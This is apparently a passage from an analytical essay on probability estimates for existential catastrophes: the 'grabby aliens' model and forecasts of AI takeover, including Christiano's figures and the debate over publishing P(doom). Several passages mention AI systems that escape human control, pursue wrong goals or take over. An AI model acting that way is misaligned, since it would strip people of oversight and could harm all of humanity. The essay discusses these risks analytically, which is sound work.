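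Vickers, Cowie and colleagues converted such answers into probabilities in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, a later survey about two possible detections. They counted "strongly disagree" as 5%, "neutral" as 50% and "strongly agree" as 95%, with 25% and 75% in between. For the claim that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, this gave an average of 28.4%, although only 6.6% of respondents agreed. Neutral answers contributed 14 of the 28.4 points. The word "probably" in the claim also makes the conversion unreliable, because someone who gives the discovery a 30% chance could strongly disagree that scientists have probably found life, and would then be counted as giving it 5%.

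### Whether they spread before we do

Even if civilizations are rare, a few that expand could come to control most of the universe. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread in all directions at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet one another. In the model, no new grabby civilization can start inside a region another already holds.

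The model has three parameters: a power that describes how the chance of a civilization grows with time, a timescale that sets how often grabby civilizations appear, and the speed at which they spread.

The power comes from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose the path from dead matter to a civilization includes *n* "hard steps", each usually taking far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing them all within a time *T* then grows as *T*ⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics to model cells that become cancerous only after several rare mutations.

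Earth's history gives a rough value for *n*. On the few planets where all the steps happen in time, the steps divide the habitable period into gaps that are equal on average, including the gap after the last step. Earth has about 1.1 billion of its 5.4 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests more than twelve. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate for *n* and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

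About 95% of stars will outlast the sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable long enough, hard steps should make nearly all civilizations appear far in the future. When Hanson and colleagues let planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans were among the earliest 1% of civilizations in almost every version they tried. Even with a limit of 10 billion years and six hard steps, humans were among the earliest 11%.

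They explain our early arrival by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that finds itself in an empty region has to arrive early, so our date is no longer surprising. They set the timescale by treating that date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin. This requires only that humans could have become grabby, not that they will.

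Because nobody sees a region occupied by a grabby civilization, Hanson and colleagues infer that such civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light. The faster a civilization spreads, the less time we would have to see it before it reached us. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would reach us after two billion years. Its light would arrive after one billion, so we would see it coming for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, we would see it coming for about 110 million years.

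With those inputs, grabby civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, a region with that many galaxies would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years across. If our descendants expand, they would meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

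The model makes it hard to be optimistic about both humanity and the search for aliens. With a power of 6, we should expect even one other civilization to have ever lived in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations stay quiet for each one that turns grabby. Someone who gives humanity a decent chance of expanding should therefore expect that our galaxy has had no others.

Critics have challenged nearly every input to these estimates. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may have been no hard steps. Instead, complex life had to wait until Earth's surface became suitable for it, and humans then evolved fairly quickly and "on time". They don't claim to have refuted the older model. In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson maintains that three to nine hard steps still explain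 most of the facts he lists reasonably well. If Mills and colleagues are right, the steep power law no longer holds, and most of the reason to find the date of our appearance surprising disappears. Kipping's odds on intelligence would also be less reliable, because he assumes that its chance of evolving stays constant once life has begun.

Another weakness is the assumption that small stars can host observers like us. Small stars make up more than three-quarters of all stars and live the longest, so the puzzle of why we appeared so early depends heavily on them. Kipping (2025) argues in *Solar Hegemony* that they are unlikely to host such observers. Hanson and colleagues had already responded to this kind of argument. They said that making small stars somewhat less habitable wouldn't resolve the puzzle, and that ruling them out almost entirely assumes life can only follow a path much like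 Earth's. For example, many planets seem to be ocean worlds, where most of the usual problems with small stars would hardly matter.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes machines that spread without lighting up or dimming whole galaxies. If expansion looks like this, we could infer much less from an empty-looking sky. Hanson and colleagues accept that no data would then support their estimate of expansion speed.

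A more philosophical objection concerns the random draw. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the self-sampling assumption, under which a person reasons as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the rival self-indication assumption, a person also gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Astronomical observations cannot settle which assumption is correct. Hanson and colleagues note that the self-indication assumption favours more quiet civilizations for each grabby one, and so a smaller chance that a civilization like ours ever expands.

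Soares makes an informal version of the argument. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, and he doesn't expect any to have a head start on us that is greater in years than their distance in light-years. Aliens who evolved a billion years before us and live half a billion light-years away could already be here, if they travel at close to the speed of light. He puts humanity's share of the universe at a sphere about 250 million light-years in radius, near the small end of what the grabby model implies. This agreement shouldn't add much confidence because, although Soares had not read the paper, he credits Hanson with many of the ideas behind his view.

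His 80% chance that a humanity without superintelligence eventually falls to aliens or their AI depends on all this. A reader who accepts even a 39% chance that the observable universe is otherwise empty could hardly put that risk above 61%, unless civilizations that don't exist yet add enough to it.

### What they would do with it

People estimate how likely aliens are to make good use of a galaxy by starting from what humans are like and considering how much of that is accidental. No astronomical or fossil evidence bears directly on the question, and nobody can expect to check a forecast about it soon.

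Aliens might share some human values, partly because they too would be products of natural selection. They would have had to find food, compete, cooperate and judge whom to trust, and evolutionary theory and game theory give some idea of what such pressures produce. Soares accepts part of this argument, and expects alien minds to overlap with human minds more than the minds of the AIs we are likely to build first do. He guesses that a universe run by a random alien species would be much better than an empty one, and that species of conscious sadists are fairly rare. But the resemblance might not last, because aliens who can redesign themselves, or who hand over control to machines, could become very different from what evolution made them.

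Consciousness might not be part of the overlap. Soares doubts that an alien species needs it to develop advanced technology, any more than an AI does. If his models contain no huge mistakes, he gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 (33% or 25%) that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are sentient. He gives a 1 in 4 chance that his models do contain huge mistakes, and says he doesn't know what his odds would be in that case. The overall probability could therefore be anywhere from 19%, if the probability in that case is zero, to 50%, if it is 100%.

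Some people reject the assumption that a human future would be better than an alien one. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, intelligent aliens are as likely to discover them as we are, and if values are arbitrary, our own descendants may not keep ours for a billion years. One reply is that even a 20% chance that what we care about is peculiar to humans is enough reason to prefer a human future, other things being equal. But this doesn't show that a human future would be much better, and other things may not be equal if aliens are wiser or better at cooperating.

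The aliens might also lose control of their own AI before they get to choose. Soares's guess that only a third of advanced species are lost this way is surprisingly low for someone so pessimistic about humanity. He explains that the problem seems "hard but not that hard", and that some species may be smarter or better coordinated than we are. A hive mind, for example, would have less reason to rush. Someone who shares his pessimism about humans and thinks they are typical would put the share much higher. On his own odds, a future under aliens who have aligned their AI has a 46% chance of being at least Pretty Good. If lost species spread as readily as the rest, the chance for a random alien arrival falls to about 31% if a third of species are lost, and to below 5% if nine in ten are.

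If aliens are on their way, how bad human extinction would be depends on these guesses. One writer argued that discovering an alien civilization nearby would make humanity replaceable, because somebody else would settle the galaxy and there is no good reason to think humans are better than average. Critics answered that our replacements might not share our values, and that even the resources of one solar system could support far more value than Earth does now. On the grabby model, the replacements are also hundreds of millions of light-years away, so our region could lie empty for a very long time. The loss after they arrive depends on how much value they would create compared with humans, and Soares tentatively favours humans by orders of magnitude.

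## The case for publishing rough numbers

People who publish rough numbers about AI give several reasons besides Soares's, which is that even an unstable number is more informative than a word like "unlikely". Most concern what readers can do with a number but not with a description. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its nonprofit board in September 2026, posted a full list of numbers in April 2023 to clear up a misunderstanding, after some people misread a few he had quoted on a podcast.

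### Christiano's three answers

People often asked Christiano how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, which he thought was several questions with different answers. He put the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people end up governing the world, at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that more than half of all humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that can make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same period.

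These three figures overlap, so adding them would count some possibilities more than once, whereas the table counts each only once. The 22% combines 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other mistakes during very fast technological change, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

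| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| No takeover, but an irreversibly worse future | 9% | 15% | 24% |
| Neither | 0% | 54% | 54% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The table places every takeover within the ten years. Christiano thought almost all of the risk fell in that period, and said his views weren't precise enough to separate out the rest.

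The informal label "P(doom)" had obscured the differences between these answers. Christiano had put the chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI at 10–20%. When a tweet gave his P(doom) as 50% and described it as the chance of AI killing everyone, a reader asked whether he had changed his mind. He replied that he still guessed 10–20% for loss of control, and that the tweet probably referred to his estimate for an irreversibly worse future. Another reader, who put the chance of that outcome at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their estimates were not further apart. Christiano counts takeover as one way of ruining the future, so his 46% for a ruined future has to be at least as large as his 22% for takeover, even if both numbers are rough.

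Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", which is rougher than rounding 22% to 20%. He said his 50% might become 66% or 33% on another day, which doubles or halves the odds. The same change would move 22% to about 36% or 12%.

One commenter suggested treating each day's answer as random variation around a steadier underlying belief. If Christiano's answers usually fell between 33% and 66% and averaged 50%, he could publish the average and the range instead of whichever number he happened to think of that day. This would take little effort and remove some of the noise. But the range would show only how much his answers vary, and all of them could be far from the truth. Someone else partly addressed this problem by asking how far he would expect his numbers to move if he were a superforecaster, a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments,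 and had reviewed all the public information and thought hard about it.

### Finding the size and source of a disagreement

In 2022 Christiano replied to an essay by Yudkowsky arguing that AI was very likely to kill everyone. He began with 19 points of agreement, including many of the claims that made the problem seem urgent. In the discussion that followed, he put his own estimate of the risk of losing control in this way at "more like 20% than 99.99%". The odds implied by those two figures differ by a factor of about 40,000. One reader, who would have guessed anything from 30% to 90% for Christiano, was relieved to see the number. The reader asked for more estimates like it, and preferred quick ones to a norm of publishing only airtight ones.

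Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes the same case for public debate in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants in congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI assume that the risk is large enough to matter, he said, but they rarely state the belief they start from. He wants a reference set of probabilities so that people can say whether they are more or less worried than those who supplied it, and why. The institute's 2022 tournament produced one such set. On average, experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters at 1%.

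Once people have put numbers on the steps of an argument, they can look for the step they dispute. Karger's institute later brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that it would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Their risk estimates were also much closer when they considered a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous. Some of the narrowing may come from the wider set of outcomes, though, since it included cases where AI halves the population but doesn't wipe it out.

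A smaller example comes from the comments on Christiano's post. One commenter split the risk into the chance that governments and companies fail to respond adequately and the chance of disaster if they do fail, which the commenter put above 95%. Christiano said he would give about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, and thought the gap reflected a real disagreement about how hard the technical problem is. The commenter then explained that the 95% assumed people had tried and not done enough. That assumption makes disaster close to certain, however hard the technical problem is. Part of the gap came from the two answering different questions, which they might not have noticed without the numbers.

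### Checking one number against another

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended invented numbers in general in *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He described a class on probability in which a student refused to estimate the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answered that a made-up 5% still reflects the knowledge that computers seldom break. Suppose the true chance is 20%. On the Brier score, saying 5% adds an average of 0.0225 to the penalty for saying 20%. Saying 50% adds 0.09, and picking a number at random adds about 0.17.

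Alexander thought invented numbers could improve on trained intuition as well as on ignorance. His example was a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women tested have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of women without cancer test positive. Most doctors say that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer, but the correct answer is 7.8%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% figure and guessed 5% would calculate about 30%, which is too high but much closer than her colleagues' intuition.

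The example makes the method look more reliable than it is for AI takeover. The doctor guesses one input and knows how accurate the test is, whereas nobody has measured any of the inputs to an estimate like Christiano's. Alexander wanted calculation as a second opinion alongside intuition, partly because people who always follow their arithmetic can talk themselves into giving all their money to a cult. Even when all the inputs are guesses, calculation can show whether they are consistent with each other.

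Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026), which he wrote after someone misinterpreted his beliefs, allows many such checks. It gives dozens of probabilities, most with arguments on each side, and invites readers to enter their own. He gave a 20% chance that the first AIs that humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity, and a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before such AIs existed. He noticed that these figures seemed to conflict. If he had settled on 20% before he thought a pause was realistic, and a pause removed all the risk, he should now say 0.6 × 20%, or 12%.

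He kept the 20% anyway, arguing that pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone well without them and that a pause may only delay the danger. He also admitted that he rounds to 20% because figures like 18% annoy people, and that he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. Readers who disagree can see which assumption they dispute.

Alexander's estimate is also closer to Christiano's than the headline figures suggest. If the first unstoppable AIs don't eliminate humanity, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. His total for a permanently worse future is 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 44%, against Christiano's 46%. The two estimates cover somewhat different outcomes and periods, so the near match is partly luck, but comparing 20% with 46% would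 be more misleading.

Two estimates that each look reasonable can imply a third that looks strange. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he gave at least 9% to extinction by 2050. A commenter divided the second number by the first and found that extinction by 2050 made up at least 75% of Buterin's P(doom), which the commenter thought far too high. The commenter's own figures, 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, imply only 17%. Buterin may have good reasons for the 75%, but he hadn't stated it, and listeners could not have worked it out if he had said only that he was worried about AI.

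### Comparing a number with later ones

Karger compares forecasts of existential risk to forecasts of inflation. Since the 1960s, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly collected forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, so economists can follow how expectations change. He would like a similar record for catastrophic risks, including people's views on which policies would help.

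Individuals leave such records too. In March 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI kills us at about 33%, adding that he went back and forth more than he could justify. In 2026 he gave 20% for nearly the same outcome, so he seems to have become more optimistic, unless this is just more wavering.

Christiano's record is longer and harder to interpret. In 2023 he put the probability of takeover by AI that humans build at 15%, without giving a date. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so at the least he now expected the danger sooner.

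Two months later, he said on another podcast that takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. In ratio terms, his September estimate of 4% already fit that description, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But readers of Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, could easily conclude that his estimate had more than doubled. He did have new reasons to worry, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but his remark is too loose to show how much they changed his estimate.

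The condition attached to a number also matters. In the same interview, Christiano said the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Plotting 4%, 10% and 50% as three estimates of the same probability would mix answers to different questions.

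### Giving up the shelter of a vague word

The claim that AI "could" cause extinction is hard to get wrong, because "could" fits both a one-in-two chance and a one-in-a-million chance. An example of this vagueness came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused developers of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two of his former colleagues backed him publicly. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

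Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in a 9 September post that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (reproduced in TechSpot, 2026). His estimate specifies an outcome and a deadline and rules out probabilities of 10% or less, but a reader can't tell whether he meant 11% or 60%. Hubinger also thought the risk from current models was low. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026), he worried that companies would hand AI development over to AIs, which could quickly produce far more capable systems with the wrong goals.

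Writers can also protect themselves by giving cautious numbers. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled objecting at the time, based on private correspondence, that more than 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%. The commenter complained that when writers stick to the low end of what they believe, readers remember the lowest figure and never learn what researchers think.

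Publishing a number also lets others hold the author to it. Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. A reader replied that Alexander should then be willing to risk $1,000 to win $3,000, which is a fair bet at 25%.

The case for publishing rough numbers doesn't require them to be accurate, and the people who make it don't ask others to adopt their numbers. Christiano said that only one figure on his 2023 list, the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build, had much to do with his day job. He didn't recommend deferring to that figure, and still less to the others. Karger said that the experts and the superforecasters "might both be wrong", and that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

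Audiences may not hear it that way. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, as Axios noted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), but almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of disaster. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Christiano's list came with several paragraphs of warnings against that assumption, while Hubinger qualified his sentence only with the word "personally".

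## The case against numbers for unprecedented outcomes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They made this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They worry about officials citing such forecasts to restrict what people may do, for example by stopping companies from openly releasing AI models. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, or to academics and companies forecasting extinction.

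A government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, whereas someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not, because anyone can decline the bet. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster could draw that explanation from only three sources: past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers are similar is partly a matter of intuition, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is much less constrained for a country leaving the eurozone, which could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons.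 Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, the source of most of the uncertainty.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI ranging from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The smaller harms are observable and may provide some evidence about the larger ones. But the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would give a very low chance of extinction and would reflect current AI rather than the later systems people worry about.

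A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Some assume that a human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address the chance of losing control of AI.

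The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Among superforecasters who gave nonzero estimates, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons were the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the Earth to make its computers run faster.

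A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compared a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to show that the first is better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, a common alternative. They suspect that most errors in estimates of AI risk are overestimates, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to study it, and because a high P(doom) can signal commitment to the cause.

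### Making policy without the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high.

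A measure that has large drawbacks and helps only if AI is dangerous will fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test whether the true risk is 0.01% or 50%, so for such measures the test has the same effect as setting the risk to zero. They defend this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a principle about legitimate government, and better forecasts wouldn't settle whether it is right. Someone who thinks companies also need to justify exposing everyone to a possible catastrophe will disagree about where the burden belongs.

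Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She thought the claim that restrictions would increase the risk raised the question of how much. She also pointed to Metaculus users' forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while news outlets published conflicting verdicts. Russia invaded on 24 February. Wars have many precedents, though, so this success doesn't answer the objection about AI.

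In Hickman's AI example, an imagined sceptic puts the chance of extinction at about one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely", which supports Hickman's case for numbers. But it also shows how easily a forecasting professional can go wrong with very small probabilities.

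Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface describing the newer estimates as no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't expect to stop anyone from publishing numbers, but they hope to reach the policymakers who hear those estimates. Narayanan also advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that asks for forecasts about AI, and considers it extremely valuable.

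*A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* endorses expected-value arithmetic for biological risks, citing a 2019 warning of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, against which most countries could prepare for a dollar or two per person per year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, so their position does not depend on AI stalling. They think people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that this slower adaptation will set the pace of change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risk.

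### A belief or a prediction?

Soares put something like 90% on the claim that, if someone produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. This estimate drew the charge of "fan fiction" under Soares's 2022 essay. A reader objected that nobody has observed a single superintelligence or knows how to measure consciousness. Someone replied that the 90% meant roughly "I'm pretty sure". On this reading, the number expressed how strongly Soares held the belief and wasn't a workable prediction.

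The reply is right that people can report beliefs honestly without data, but a reported probability still implies a prediction. The critic took 90% to mean that Soares could make ten claims of similar uncertainty and be wrong only once, which is close to what calibration means. If Soares thought that only six in ten such claims of his were true, he wouldn't be 90% sure of this one.

The reply is harder to defend when other people act on the number. Soares can use his own credence in his own decisions, because he has nothing better. A reader needs some reason to think that people who reason as Soares does are more often confident of truths than of falsehoods. If they would have said 90% just as readily in a world where most superintelligences were conscious, the reader learns only about Soares from the number and should not change their odds.

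Such numbers can influence decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He didn't know how worried he should be, but he reasoned that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

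Gowers's figure of eight million lives is 0.001 multiplied by a world population of about 8.2 billion, which works only if the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it saves about 8,200 lives on average. Gowers doesn't adopt anybody's estimate, but his figure assumes a higher risk than the lowest answers in the 2022 tournament. Someone who wanted to abandon a career because of that calculation would need to know whose estimate to trust, and knowing that each estimate faithfully describes a belief wouldn't help.

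### What one number leaves out

Even people who worry a great deal about AI complain about P(doom). One called it a dumb meme, partly because "doom" has no fixed meaning. This critic had met people who put their P(doom) at about zero even though they thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humans, because they thought it would keep a few thousand for science or for trade with aliens.

A single probability also hides the conditions it depends on. One person gave a 7% chance that any human will be alive in a hundred years, rising to 98% if all AI research magically stopped. A headline of "93% doom" would hide that this person considers almost all of the danger avoidable. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) complained that an unconditional figure makes extinction look like a constant of nature. Conversely, some people give a low number because they assume humanity will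 notice the danger and slow down, but their listeners may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary.

The host of *Doom Debates*, a podcast that regularly asks guests for their P(doom), defended the question. He agreed that arguing over 30% or 70% would waste everyone's time if most people were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests didn't accept that range, so he thought the answer gave about one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A yes-or-no answer that splits people one-third to two-thirds carries 0.92 bits, close to his estimate. He cited a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who said over 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said under 0.1%. He thought this difference largely explained their disagreement about policy. But their policy views may also have influenced their numbers, in which case asking each man whether he wanted to halt AI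 development would have given about the same information.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* uses a person's P(doom) to decide what to discuss with them. An answer of 80% from someone at an AI company calls for a discussion of what that person should be doing. An answer below 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Used this way, the number sorts people into camps, which Yudkowsky complained about in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, where he compared P(doom) to an astrological sign.

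He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Commenters asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant lowering the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. So any precise version of his question also needs a probability.

### Chains of steps and other methods

Some forecasters estimate the probability of a catastrophe by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of each. If a catastrophe requires ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is about 11%. At 90% per step it would be 35%, and at 70% under 3%. Hardly anyone can tell 70% from 80% for an event without precedent, yet over ten steps that difference changes the answer almost fourfold.

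The choice of which outcome to split matters even more. Someone who lists ten things that must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each of them 80%, ends up with an 89% chance of catastrophe. The defender of P(doom) warned a commenter who had listed possible obstacles to superintelligence about the "multiple stage fallacy". Forecasters commit this fallacy when they forget other routes to the same outcome, or don't raise the later probabilities enough after supposing that the earlier steps have happened.

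One remedy is to give each step a range. Bates did this for out-of-control AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, with steps whose probabilities were uncertain by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk was about 1.6%, with the true figure more likely than not below 3%. Participants in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* argued over using the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 1% and 49% is 7%, while the ordinary average is 25%. One participant who favoured the geometric mean as the default conceded that there was a reasonable case for ordinary averages too.

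Someone who has to act without knowing which risk figure is true needs the ordinary average of the possible figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she gives a 75% chance that the risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 41%, her overall probability of catastrophe is 11%. So even if Bates is right that the risk is probably below 3%, a decision-maker could still need a much higher number.

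Other methods of estimating such risks have their own weaknesses. In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed ten of them in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They judged each method on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, demands on researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy, and found that none was best for every purpose. They were more critical of researchers in the field, who often kept citing numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available.

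Seth Baum replied the same year in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He found that easier methods tend to give worse results, so better numbers will take more work. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability. They don't need an estimate to adopt a cheap safeguard that is worth having at any plausible level of risk, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. But the choice between halting AI development and racing ahead does depend on how likely disaster is, so Baum's argument gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support in that case.

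### When estimates agree

Yudkowsky points out in his thread that people who give the same probability can have wildly different models of the world, which is a reason not to take comfort when several researchers arrive at similar figures. Two people might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone but gives governments a 90% chance of stopping it. The other expects nobody to stop it but gives it a 90% chance of being harmless. News that governments had abandoned all regulation should greatly raise the first person's estimate and hardly change the second's.

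Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know.

Estimates may also converge without anyone learning anything about AI, because people have seen one another's. The critic who called P(doom) a dumb meme imagined people guessing the number of beans in a jar. Someone writes down 1,000, and an expert who would have said 5,000 sees this and writes 3,000. That may be sensible for the expert, but the average of the two guesses falls from 3,000 to 2,000 because the first guess now counts more than once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in future tournaments. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts,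 since nobody could wait for the outcome, and its published medians are now an obvious starting point for new forecasts.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover, but mostly valued conditional estimates, such as the chance of takeover if AIs turn out to be scheming or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Two people who both put the overall chance of takeover at 10% can discover from these estimates that they disagree. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, but it implies that the overall estimate adds little.

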